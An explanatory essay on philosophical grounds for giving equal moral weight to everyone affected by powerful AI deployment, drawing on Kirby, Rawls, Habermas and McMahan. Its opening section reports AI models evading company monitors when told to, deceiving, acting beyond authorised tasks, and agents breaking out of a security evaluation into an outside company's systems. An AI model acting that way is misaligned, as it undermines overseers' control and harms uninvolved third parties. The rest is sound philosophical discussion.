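# Grounds for equal weight among those affected by the deployment of powerful AI

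## What equal weight means and who decides on deployment now

In moral and political philosophy, equal weight is the idea that when a choice affects several people, each person's interests count as much as the similar interests of anyone else. It is part of a wider claim, which philosophers call basic equality, that all or nearly all human beings are equals in some fundamental moral respect. Equal weight is relevant to any decision that affects people who did not make it, such as where to build a dam, whether to approve a drug, or whether to deploy a powerful AI system. Deployment means making the system available for use, inside or outside the company that built it. The developer, the company that builds the system and decides on its release, can benefit or endanger a great many people. The affected parties are the people whose interests the decision changes or puts at risk, whether or not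 they use the system.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

On 3 September 2026 the American company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can carry out long tasks on a computer. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own scale. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer the browser was running on. OpenAI released the model after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

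That phrase comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can also delay a release while safety concerns remain open.

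The committee has used that power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring as a public benefit corporation. The coalition found no public evidence that the committee, made up of part-time directors, has dedicated staff. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the board of the corporation the nonprofit oversees.

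When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and that it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the revision was under way. It had not appeared when OpenAI rated Astra two weeks later, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work in order to strengthen and test the safeguards, so the complaint is less about effort than about who could have checked them against a standard fixed in advance.

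OpenAI released Astra despite at least one known drawback. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In other tests, Astra kept to its restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. OpenAI judged that this improvement outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring, and it made that judgement for everyone an error would affect.

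On 28 September, by contrast, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model deceived more than its predecessor and tended to act beyond the tasks that users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making sure it does not turn lazy when it meets an obstacle, according to Reporter.gr's Greek account of Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*. Users gain from a persistent model, but if it tries to use outside services without permission, the people who run those services may be harmed.

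Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most affected people belong to none of these groups. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others and was not part of the test. Another experimental model accessed an Australian health system's database, Rai reports. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so these cases don't measure Astra's own risk, but they show that a failure can affect people who are not OpenAI's customers. The shelving also affected outsiders, since some would have benefited from a more capable model, and OpenAI did not need their agreement either.

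### What outside bodies can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include Astra. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. The Act does not require a developer to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

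In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). California law has more force because a developer risks penalties if it breaches the safety framework it has published under the state's AI statute. However, OpenAI wrote its own framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders, but this wording does not require it to.

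Two later steps slightly widened the group involved. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. On 30 November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI called on other leading developers to agree on common safety standards and to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. Assessors bring expertise and some independence, but they do not represent the people at risk. The Commission comes closer, since it answers to a parliament that EU citizens elect, but a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital runs the same software as one in Lyon has no such link.

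### Weight, say and refusal

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, its directors may consider only that mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If they follow this perfectly and count everyone's interests equally, the nurse in Nairobi has equal weight but still has no part in the decision.

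"Equal weight" can mean three things, which are often confused. Equal weight for interests means whoever decides gives a gain or loss of a given size the same importance, no matter whose it is. An equal say means each person has the same influence over the decision. An equal power to refuse means each person can block an option by withholding consent.

A small case shows how they differ. A reservoir is about to overflow, and a single commissioner must choose which of two valleys to flood. Three households live in the east valley, and each would lose 10 units of well-being if it were flooded. One household lives in the west valley and would lose 40. If nobody acts, the dam fails and all four households lose 40 each.

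- The commissioner, counting every unit alike, floods the east: a total loss of 30 instead of 40. The eastern households had equal weight and no say.
- If the four households vote and each protects itself, the east wins by three to one and the water goes west.
- If each household can refuse, each valley blocks the plan that would flood it. Unless they strike a bargain, the dam fails.

A veto favours whatever happens when people cannot agree, and this effect grows with the number of people who hold one. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing a given release, about eight thousand would probably refuse, and a single refusal would be enough to block it. A universal veto over deployment would therefore in practice be a rule against deployment, and that rule would also leave some people worse off.

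Even when only interests are being weighed, the unit of measurement matters. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts deaths and injuries, where each person adds the same amount, but it also counts dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* does too, with a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A dollar threshold may be easy to apply, but it does not give equal weight to people's interests, because dollar losses depend on how much people own. A fire in one large data centre can cost more than the ruin of a hundred thousand subsistence farmers, even though the farmers are left far worse off.

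### Equal worth and equal authority

Political philosophers have often treated the sentence "all human beings are equals" as common ground. Kirby (2017), in *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*, argues that it hides two different claims. Equal worth is the claim that each person's good matters as much as the comparable good of anyone else. Equal authority is the claim that no one is by nature entitled to rule anyone else.

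Authority here means a right to rule, which is the ability to give another person a decisive reason to act just by determining that she should. Kirby calls authority fundamental when it does not derive from an earlier act such as consent or delegation. A manager's authority over an employee is not fundamental, because it derives from the contract the employee signed. Plato and Aristotle gave fundamental authority to those who best knew the ends of life. Under equal authority, no one has fundamental authority over others by superior birth or wisdom.

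Both claims come in two versions. An older version of equal worth treats each person as equally valuable, somewhat like a sacred object. Kirby finds it in the Christian doctrine that souls are equal before God, and points out that it was compatible with a society of peasants and kings. The modern version gives equal weight to each person's welfare. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, held that the happiness of the most helpless pauper is as large a part of the general happiness as the richest citizen's.

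Kirby's democratic conception of authority gives everyone an equal right to determine the laws that bind all. Each person then has only a tiny share of authority, and a majority can overrule her. His liberal conception gives each person authority only over herself, so anyone else needs her consent to rule her. The two conceptions cannot both be fundamental, but one can rest on the other. In John Locke's theory, for example, free individuals consent to a government, and a parliament gets its authority from them.

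The democratic conception most naturally supports an equal say, and the liberal conception most naturally supports a power to refuse. Both fit AI deployment only loosely. When OpenAI released Astra, it exposed people to a risk but did not command anyone. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) counts such exposure as part of the power that one agent has over another, and holds that power is more worrying, other things equal, the more people it reaches. But an agent can have power over someone without claiming a right to rule her. An objector who starts from equal authority therefore needs the further premise that a person's authority over herself extends to the risks that strangers impose on her life and property. Many people will grant this for a large risk, but almost nobody can grant it for every risk, since driving a car would then require the consent of every pedestrian.

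Kirby mainly argues that a theory based on one of his two claims has trouble justifying the other. If equal worth is the foundation, political institutions exist to promote people's good, and their authority depends on how well they do so and does not require consent. Since some people know better than others what promotes the good, they have a claim to direct the rest, and equal worth does not rule this out. A theorist could avoid this conclusion by treating autonomy, the governing of one's own life, as a good that outweighs all others combined, but few find that plausible.

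A theory founded on equal authority can accept that everyone's good matters equally, but it holds that the truth of this claim does not entitle anyone to use force to act on it. The claim can guide public decisions only to the extent that people agree on it. This position is more accommodating than its rival because it can affirm both equal authority and the equal importance of everyone's good, as long as authority comes first. Kirby concedes two weaknesses. Some people will refuse any terms, and the theory risks no longer treating them as equals. It is also hard to say why equal authority is true. Locke could appeal to God's will and Kant to the nature of reason, but most of their present-day heirs avoid both.

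The argument shows less about voting than it may seem to. Someone who starts from equal worth can still favour an equal say as a means, on the ground that people who decide alone tend to misjudge the interests of those who cannot answer back. Kirby himself mentions Thomas Jefferson, who backed democracy as the best way to find a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent. Such support lasts only while an equal say remains the best means. If a developer understood its model better than anyone else and weighed all interests alike, equal worth would give outsiders no grounds to object to being left out. Their objection would have to rest on equal authority. If equal authority is the foundation, even a release that would save many lives needs a decision procedure that people have reason to accept, however good the developer's forecasts.

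Neither claim requires equal shares of goods. Kirby separates basic equality, which people have whether or not others recognise it, from distributional equality, which a society may or may not achieve. A doctor who gives all the morphine to one of her two patients because only that one is in pain has still weighed them equally. Similarly, equal weight might well support OpenAI's choice to limit Astra's strongest security tools to a small group of testers, if defenders can then repair flaws before attackers find them. Giving everyone the same tools would be an equal share, but the people with the least protected computers could suffer most from it. Equal weight does require a justification that counts the people without access as heavily as the people with it, and a customer's willingness to pay is not such a justification.

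### The questions in order

Anyone who assigns weights in decisions like these has to answer several questions, and the early answers limit the later ones.

1. What makes people equals in the first place? A common answer is that they share a capacity for moral deliberation. It has to explain why people who have more of the capacity do not count for more, and what is owed to infants and others who lack it.
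2. Who is affected? And does a larger stake, meaning a larger difference between how well a person fares under one option and under another, earn more weight?
3. Does better judgement earn a larger say? A security engineer can read Astra's test results, and most hospital patients cannot.
4. Do AI systems themselves count, or people whose abilities technology has greatly enhanced? If deliberation is the ground of equality, the question is hard to avoid.
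5. Which rule turns the weights into a decision? At the reservoir, adding up losses, voting and vetoing gave three different results.
6. Should the rule work on what people want now, or on what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer?
7. By what procedure could a developer or a government carry any of this out for billions of people, beyond the public consultations that some developers have held?

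## Grounding equality in the capacity for moral deliberation

Most attempts to explain why people are equals start from their capacity to weigh reasons, form a view of what makes a life worth living, and hold themselves to rules they think fair. On this view, everyone with this capacity for moral deliberation has equal moral standing, however much they differ in wealth, strength or charm.

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, rejects the view that all human beings are equals because they are human. He imagines aliens that look like green slime but turn out to have a capacity for rational, autonomous agency. Their belonging to another species would not justify treating them with less respect. If that is right, the ground of equality is a capacity, and humans are the only creatures known to have enough of it. Philosophers usually rely on the same capacity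 to explain why a person's claims outweigh a horse's. It is hard for one capacity to support both conclusions, because a capacity that gives people higher status than horses may also give some people higher status than others.

### Rawls's two moral powers

John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave this view its best-known form. He named two capacities, which he came to call the moral powers:

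- The capacity for a conception of the good lets a person form a view about what is valuable in life and pursue it by rational means.
- The capacity for a sense of justice lets her understand principles of justice and act on them, and it includes a desire to do so that is normally effective.

For Rawls, anyone who has these powers to a certain minimum degree is a moral person and has a claim to equal justice. The minimum is low. Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, points out that a moral person may often act unjustly, since no one would count as a moral person if the test required perfect knowledge and unfailing good intentions. Rawls never fixed the minimum exactly, saying only that the overwhelming majority of mankind meets it, and he included those, such as children, who have the potential to meet it.

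The equality of moral persons shapes the rest of Rawls's theory. In a thought experiment he called the original position, Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth or place in it. He gave everyone's representative the same influence over the choice because he already took moral persons to be equals, so the thought experiment cannot also prove that they are. As Andersson notes, if some people had higher standing than others, their representatives ought to have more influence. Rawls's reason for choosing the moral powers is instead a form of reciprocity: "Those who can give justice are owed justice."

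### Habermas on what arguing assumes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reached a similar conclusion by another route. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he examined what people already assume when they argue about right and wrong, rather than looking for a valuable trait inside each person.

1. Someone who argues that a rule is right claims that others should accept it because of the reasons for it, and not because of threats or tricks.
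2. This claim makes sense only if anyone able to speak and act may join the argument, question any statement, make statements of her own and express her needs, and if nobody forces her into silence.
3. So a person who argues that some of those affected have no right to object denies something that she assumes by arguing. Habermas, following his colleague Karl-Otto Apel, called this a performative contradiction.
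4. The test for a rule is therefore whether everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in such an argument. This is the discourse principle.

On this view, people have an equal right to object, which is closer to equal authority than to equal worth. Ordinary adults differ in skill, which affects who persuades whom, but they all have the same right. A clumsy speaker's objection needs an answer as much as an eloquent speaker's, and if the eloquent speaker wins, it should be because her reasons are better.

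The principle still needs a threshold, because the ability to speak and act also comes in degrees. A more serious difficulty is that the assumptions of argument bind people only while they argue. Habermas replied that nobody who shares a life with others can give up arguing altogether. That is probably true, but a person can argue with her colleagues and ignore everyone else. The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer objected that a duty to answer good arguments applies to the arguments themselves, whereas we owe moral duties to people however well they argue. When OpenAI published its reasons for releasing Astra, it made claims of the kind Habermas had in mind, and on his view a nurse at risk from the release had a right to dispute them. A company that released a model without giving reasons would not contradict the assumptions of argument, but it would hardly have treated her better.

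### The objection from degrees

The main objection to grounding equality in deliberation is that people are not equally good at it. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, sets out the argument in a form that applies to any version of the view:

1. If a person has some basic moral property, such as worth, something about her explains why. She has worth because she has a certain non-moral property, and anything with that property has worth.
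2. The plausible candidates, such as rationality, empathy, agency and a sense of justice, are scalar properties, meaning that they come in degrees.
3. People have them to different degrees.
4. If having some of the property gives a person some worth, then, other things equal, having more of it gives her more worth.
5. So people do not have equal worth.

The argument depends on its fourth step. Arneson called this step a "pressure of reason" in a 2014 essay, having illustrated it with height in 1999. If someone holds that being taller is better, that height determines moral status, and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen of the moral universe, it is hard to see why a person well over six feet should not outrank one who is barely over it. The pressure is only a presumption that a good enough reason could defeat, but the defender of equality has to supply that reason.

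The argument threatens both equal worth and equal authority, since each needs some ground. Kirby sees a small advantage for the defender in this, because basic equality is true if people are equal in even one basic moral property.

The objection concerns what people are before they have done anything, not differences in their conduct. Arneson separates earned from unearned worth. A criminal can forfeit rights and a rescuer can deserve praise without any change in the standing each had to begin with. Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, makes the similar point that the same principles make blameworthy acts punishable whoever commits them.

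Some moral theories avoid this problem. Utilitarians count interests and don't need to rank the people who have them. But Arneson warns that a utilitarian who thinks intellectual achievement is by far the greatest good will end up favouring gifted people, because their interests will be larger. David Gauthier's contract theory also avoids the problem, but it has a more serious drawback. It reduces morality to constraints that self-interested people would find it rational to accept, so those who can neither make credible threats nor offer anything useful receive little or no consideration.

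Others deny that equality needs a ground of this kind, or find the ground in religion. Kirby reads Jeremy Waldron as ultimately taking the religious view. Most recent defenders of equality accept that it needs a ground and look for a property that does not come in degrees.

### Range properties and bare properties

Rawls held that being a moral person is a range property, which means falling within a set range of some property that comes in degrees, such as length. A plank of eleven metres, for example, counts as longer than ten metres just as fully as a plank of fifty. On Rawls's view, everyone who meets the minimum for being a moral person is equally a moral person.

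Kirby argues that philosophers have confused range properties with what he calls bare properties. A bare property is the property of having a scalar property to any degree at all. Planks have different lengths, but each has a length, and nobody has to choose a cut-off such as ten metres to say so.

The difference affects the weights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we could measure the capacity for moral deliberation on a scale from 0 to 1, though no such scale exists. Ana scores 0.9, Ben 0.6, Carla 0.3 and Dev 0.05, for a total of 1.85. Under proportional weighting, each person's share is their score divided by that total, so Ana gets 0.9 ÷ 1.85, or about 49 per cent. The range property in this example is having a score of at least 0.2.

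| Person | Capacity | Proportional weight | Range property | Bare property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| Ben | 0.6 | 32% | 33% | 25% |
| Carla | 0.3 | 16% | 33% | 25% |
| Dev | 0.05 | 3% | 0% | 25% |

These weights can change a decision. Suppose that Carla lives alone in the reservoir's west valley and would lose 40 units of well-being in a flood, while Ana, Ben and Dev live in the east and would lose 10 each. With equal weights, the commissioner floods the east. With proportional weights, Carla's loss counts for 40 × 0.162, or about 6.5, and the other three losses together count for 10 × 0.838, or about 8.4, so the commissioner floods the west, even though Carla would lose more than the other three combined.

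Both replies to the objection avoid this result and protect Carla. (Dev, who falls below the threshold, raises a separate problem about people who can barely deliberate or cannot do so at all.) But the range property protects her only as long as the threshold stays where it is. If it moves to 0.35, Ana and Ben get half the weight each and Carla gets none, though nothing about her has changed. The commissioner can then flood her valley as if nobody lived there. Kirby makes this complaint against Rawls. For any proposed range, a critic can propose a slightly different one, and if the range itself is the ground of equality, no further fact explains why one is right and the other wrong.

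Arneson considers making the line thick. For example, everyone below 0.1 might clearly fall short and everyone above 0.25 clearly qualify, with uncertain cases between. A tiny difference would then no longer separate a full person from a non-person. But the position of the thick line would still be arbitrary, and the gap between Carla and Ana would remain.

Basing equality on having the capacity at all requires no threshold above zero, but it raises a different difficulty. Arneson imagines a creature that sets only three goals in its life, one per decade, and each time the goal is to have lunch. If the capacity to set any goals is the ground of equality, this creature is everyone's equal. He argues that people actually value the capacity to set sensible goals at a reasonable pace and to sort through complex considerations in doing so, which comes in degrees.

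Arneson finds the same fault in a proposal by Harry Frankfurt, who defined a person as a being with second-order volitions, meaning that it wants some of its desires, and not others, to move it to act. A creature either has such volitions or lacks them. But a deer in heat might feel a passing revulsion at its desire to graze and briefly will that desire to stop, without any reasoning. Nobody would think that this deer had a higher moral status than other deer. Arneson's examples suggest that the features a creature simply has or lacks tend to be too slight to support equal standing, while the features weighty enough to support it come in degrees.

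Kirby argues that most defenders of equality since Rawls have relied on a bare property, often without noticing, and that this only moves the problem. Their argument usually has two stages. Creatures below a certain level of general intelligence cannot reflect on their own conduct and those above it can, so the line is no longer arbitrary. But some people reflect more deeply than others, so if reflection matters, the reason to give people unequal weight returns at the second stage.

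Tom Parr and Adam Slavny ground equality in a person's interest in being the author of her own life. They argue that this interest does not vary with how well she exercises the capacity, because someone who exercises it badly still exercises it. Kirby replies that this assumes what is in dispute, since someone with a more complete, consistent and considered view of the good might have a stronger interest in living by it.

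Parr and Slavny's view fits common sense about ordinary adults. A man who plans his life badly does not obviously lose less than someone who plans well when others take over his life. But this concerns what he stands to lose. It supports giving equal weight to equal losses, and it would hold even if no one's moral standing were based on the capacity for deliberation.

### Carter's refusal to grade people

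The political philosopher Ian Carter accepts that people above the threshold, an absolute minimum of moral agency, have unequal capacities. He argues that respect requires others not to evaluate the capacities on which a person's standing rests, and he calls this opacity respect. As Kirby reconstructs the argument, people can praise, blame and resent one another only if they see one another as agents, and looking too closely at how someone's agency works threatens to explain it away.

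For ordinary adults, this means that an official may check whether someone meets the minimum but must not inquire further. A polling clerk does roughly this when he finds a voter's name on the register and asks nothing about her judgement.

An official must assess people's capacities to see who meets the minimum, so Christiano worries that it seems to beg the question to forbid a second assessment that might reveal a higher threshold. Christiano also worries that the duty not to make that second assessment, even if it holds, shows only that people must treat one another as if they were equals.

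The second worry matters less to someone who assigns weights than to a philosopher who wants to know what people are really worth. The commissioner at the reservoir needs a rule for treating Ana and Carla, and "as if equal" is one. But Kirby has an objection that applies even to this rule. If the point of not looking is to protect agency, the duty not to look should be stronger towards people who have more agency to lose. When refusing to look had serious drawbacks, the commissioner would have a better excuse for examining Carla than Ana.

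Kirby also denies that looking inside destroys agency. In English common law, a killer who lost control because of provocation was guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. The court examined his self-control and reduced his blame, yet still held him responsible. Christopher Bennett defends Carter by arguing that courts in such cases only establish what the defendant can be said to have done, given his intentions and reasons. Kirby answers that establishing this means assessing how much agency the defendant exercised, and Kirby seems right about this.

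A more modest argument supports the same policy. Arneson observes that the relevant capacities have many dimensions and are hard to measure from behaviour, and that prejudice sways the people who judge them. A developer that graded the people its model might harm would have obvious reasons to rate its own customers highly. On this argument, equal weights are the safest rule for fallible officials, whatever people's true standing. Arneson doubts that this is all people mean by equality. He writes that nobody disputes that he is less intelligent and less disposed to be moral than many others, yet he supposes that his right to live as he chooses should count for as much as theirs.

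### Fair cooperation and the luck of having talents

Andersson defends Rawls by narrowing the claim. Rawls was writing about distributive justice, which in his theory concerns how participants in a system of social cooperation should share its benefits and burdens. To take part, a person has to understand agreed rules and be willing to keep them. That is why the threshold matters, and why Andersson relies only on the sense of justice and leaves aside the capacity for a conception of the good.

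This weakens the case for giving more weight to those with a greater capacity for moral deliberation, because the threshold no longer marks the possession of something valuable that would be better to have more of. Similarly, a chess club may admit anyone who knows the rules without giving grandmasters extra moves.

The philosopher Christie Hartley objects that people can cooperate without shared rules as long as they recognise and respond to one another, as a severely disabled child does in contributing to family life. Andersson accepts that this is cooperation but holds that it is a different practice with its own principles of justice.

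Andersson admits that his argument so far explains only why the threshold matters. Someone could still hold that better cooperators deserve more consideration when a society chooses its principles. He therefore adds an argument that Rawls only sketched. People do not deserve their genes or their upbringing, and both strongly affect how well they reason about justice. Rawls thought it unfair for such advantages to determine how much each person gets. Andersson argues that it seems at least as implausible for them to determine how much each person counts. He does not claim to have proved this, since someone might still find a good reason for better participants to count for more.

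Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that reaching the threshold is also a matter of luck. If luck makes the gap between Ana and Carla irrelevant, it is unclear why it does not also make the gap between Carla and Dev irrelevant.

A defender might say that reaching the threshold for moral personhood depends less on luck than having a particular degree of capacity does. Floris answers that this difference would justify giving the threshold more weight, but not all the weight. He adds that the role of luck varies from person to person. He imagines two infants who both eventually reach the threshold, one of them born with a severe cognitive disability. The disabled child could far more easily have failed to reach it. If the threshold matters because reaching it depends less on luck, it matters less in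 that child's case, so the supposed ground of equality itself comes in degrees.

Andersson's version withstands this objection better than most because he says that giving weight to luck needs a justification, not that luck is always irrelevant. The nature of cooperation explains why the luck of being able to take part should matter, but it gives no similar reason for the luck of being especially good at it. So among ordinary adults who share a system of cooperation, differences in moral capacity give nobody a larger claim.

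This defence has a narrower scope, and Andersson himself says that the same reasoning would be highly implausible for morality as a whole. A developer's engineers and a nurse in another country may both belong to a world economy, but if a faulty model shuts down her hospital, the harm does not seem to be a matter of how to share what they have jointly produced. To apply his defence to deployment, one would have to show either that everyone a release endangers cooperates with the developer in the relevant sense, or that a similar argument works for duties not to harm strangers.

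### Christiano on reflection and rational capacity

Christiano wants a ground that also covers such duties. He presents the problem as a trilemma, three claims that cannot all be true: that a person's status depends on the degree to which she has certain traits, that people have these traits to relevantly different degrees, and that people have equal status. Appealing to a threshold is not enough for him, since a real threshold requires a large jump at the line and only negligible differences beyond it.

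He locates the jump in the human capacity for reflection. Other mammals anticipate the future and follow something like social norms, but human beings also question their norms and change them. The history of morality, science and philosophy is largely a record of people doing this. He argues that because people can run their own lives by values they understand, it is fitting not to use them merely for someone else's purposes.

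Christiano calls this status non-comparative. An observer can see that Carla runs her own life and conclude, without comparing her with Ana, that nobody may treat her as a mere tool.

Kirby accepts the jump but not the equality. A hierarchy in which some people may use others more freely is easy to imagine, and he suggests that this has arguably been the dominant political theory in history. If reflection gives someone a right not to be used, greater reflection might give a stronger right. Christiano concedes part of this, allowing that when one of two people has to go over the side of a lifeboat, a difference in rational capacity might strengthen the reason to spare one of them. So his argument protects every ordinary adult against being a mere instrument, but it does not by itself make them equals when their claims conflict, which is when weights matter most.

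To go further, Christiano offers two options and leans only slightly towards the second.

- Differences in rational capacity bring some differences in status, so people are equal in one respect and unequal in another. Carla could count for less than Ana in a close case.
- Differences in rational capacity are like differences in natural talent. They leave status alone and call for some redistribution. Carla could then have a claim to extra help, such as a clearer explanation of a risk or someone to speak for her.

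The second option relies on the same appeal to luck, so it also faces Floris's objection, but it lacks the restriction to cooperation that helps Andersson. Christiano suggests instead that crossing the threshold changes what kind of being someone is, while a change above it leaves her the same individual. Floris doubts this. He imagines Sara, who can reflect on a wide range of moral considerations and has a complex and detailed plan for her life. If she had barely enough capacity to reach the threshold, it is not obvious that she would still be the same individual.

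Floris proposes starting instead from the attitude that others owe to anyone with moral status. If the same attitude is fitting towards everyone above the threshold, differences between ordinary adults no longer matter. The proposal depends on showing that this attitude, unlike admiration, should not be stronger towards people with greater abilities.

### Equality relative to what each person can do

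The defences so far are attempts to justify ignoring differences in capacity. Kirby suggests working with the differences instead. He imagines a row of boxes with volumes from one to a hundred cubic metres. They hold very different amounts, so their absolute potential is unequal, but their relative potential is the same because each can be empty, half full or full.

Kirby takes the idea from a neglected passage by Herbert Spiegelberg, who held that the moral value of a person's effort depends on how much of her energy and ability she puts into it, not on how much she achieves. Kirby expresses this as m = e ÷ r, where m is the moral value of her performance, e is the good she actually does, and r is the most good she could do with the abilities she has.

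Suppose Ana can do at most 90 units of good, Ben 60, Carla 30 and Dev 5. If each does half of their maximum, they produce 45, 30, 15 and 2.5 units. The results differ widely, but m is 0.5 for all four. Each of them can reach any value of m from 0 to 1, so they are exactly equal in that respect. Greater capacity still brings a larger r, so the defender does not have to deny the pressure of reason.

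A difficulty Arneson raises in discussing Kant also applies here. The ability to try is itself a psychological capacity, and people probably have it to different degrees. Someone whose childhood left her easily discouraged may find it much harder to do her best. A defender can build this ability into r, so that Carla's 30 already reflects how hard she is able to try. But then everyone can reach 100 per cent by definition. Any box can also be filled completely, and we owe nothing to boxes, so the case for equality depends on the claim that moral performance is enormously important.

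It is also unclear how equal potential would lead to equal weight. Kirby considers two people who live equally good lives in proportion to their abilities. One was born with great gifts and steers a nation through crises, and the other raises a family in a village. Their efforts have equal moral value, but the villager's make far less difference to the world, which Kirby tentatively suggests is a kind of injustice. This injustice would be a reason to give people more equal opportunities to make a difference, perhaps including a share in large public decisions. But it does not settle how heavily the commissioner should count the 40 units that Carla loses in a flood. That would require a further premise connecting a person's capacity to do good with the importance of her own welfare.

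Kirby presents the idea as a direction for research and lists other things it still needs, including a continuous range of options between a person's worst and best and an account of moral responsibility. If the idea works, differences among ordinary adults would affect what morality demands of each of them. Spiegelberg held that higher abilities bring more exacting demands. An engineer who can foresee how a model might fail would have to do more to prevent the failure than a patient who cannot, but her safety would not count for more than the patient's.

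## Grounding equality so that it covers people who cannot deliberate

On the invented scale of deliberative capacity, Dev fell below the threshold, so the commissioner at the reservoir could have ignored his losses altogether. Many real people cannot weigh reasons, including newborn babies, people with very advanced dementia and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. If the capacity for moral deliberation makes people equals, a defender of equality has to explain why these people count equally, or accept that they count for less.

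A baby will normally acquire the capacity to deliberate, and a person with dementia used to have it, but neither fact clearly justifies giving them equal weight. Rawls relied on potential when he included children. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that the potential to acquire a trait does not entitle anyone to be treated as if she already had it. A medical student, for example, may not operate on patients just because she might become a surgeon. Past capacity may explain why others should keep the promises they made to a woman before she developed dementia, but it is less clear why it would make her present pain matter as much as anyone else's. Neither potential nor past capacity covers people who have never been able to deliberate and never will be.

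### McMahan's challenge

Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), calls such people radically cognitively limited. They are conscious, but their mental capacities and inborn potential are no higher than those of the most mentally developed animals. His challenge runs as follows:

1. Most people think it permissible to kill a chimpanzee if transplanting its organs would save an adult human being.
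2. Hardly anyone thinks it permissible to kill a radically cognitively limited human being for that purpose, even to save several lives.
3. When people defend this difference, they usually cite human capacities such as self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons.
4. But the chimpanzee has these capacities to at least the same degree as the human being in the example.
5. So these capacities cannot justify the difference.

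Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, doubts that anyone can say with certainty that a human being has only an animal's capacities. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, replies that the human brain develops gradually. A conscious fetus at seven months has less capacity for reasoning, sociality and self-awareness than an adult chimpanzee, and an injury or genetic defect could stop its development there. This makes it likely that some people have only an animal's capacities, but it does not show that any particular person does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, tests of behaviour and brain activity can miss real capacities, especially in people who do not speak. Kittay mentions people with severe limitations who clearly appreciate music, and McMahan allows that they may not be among the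 people he means.

Anyone who accepts the argument can lower the standing of some humans, raise the standing of some animals, or find a ground other than mental capacity. McMahan would narrow the gap between humans and animals, mostly by changing how people treat animals. Closing it completely, by lowering humans or raising animals, has consequences that few people accept. Scientists may use primates in harmful research if the benefit to human health is large enough, and if Dev had only a primate's standing, they could use him too. An anencephalic infant is born without most of its brain and never becomes conscious. If animals' standing were raised to match, and killing that infant is as seriously wrong as many people believe, then killing an animal with no consciousness would also be seriously wrong.

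### Membership of humanity

The simplest way to include everyone is to hold that being human is enough for equal weight. Nobody is more human than anyone else, so this avoids the problem of degrees. But it is hard to explain why belonging to a species should matter so much.

The American philosopher Thomas Scanlon holds that we should act only in ways we could justify to others. He includes people who could not follow a justification because they belong to a kind whose members can normally respond to reasons, and because being born to human parents gives other humans reason to treat them as fellow humans.

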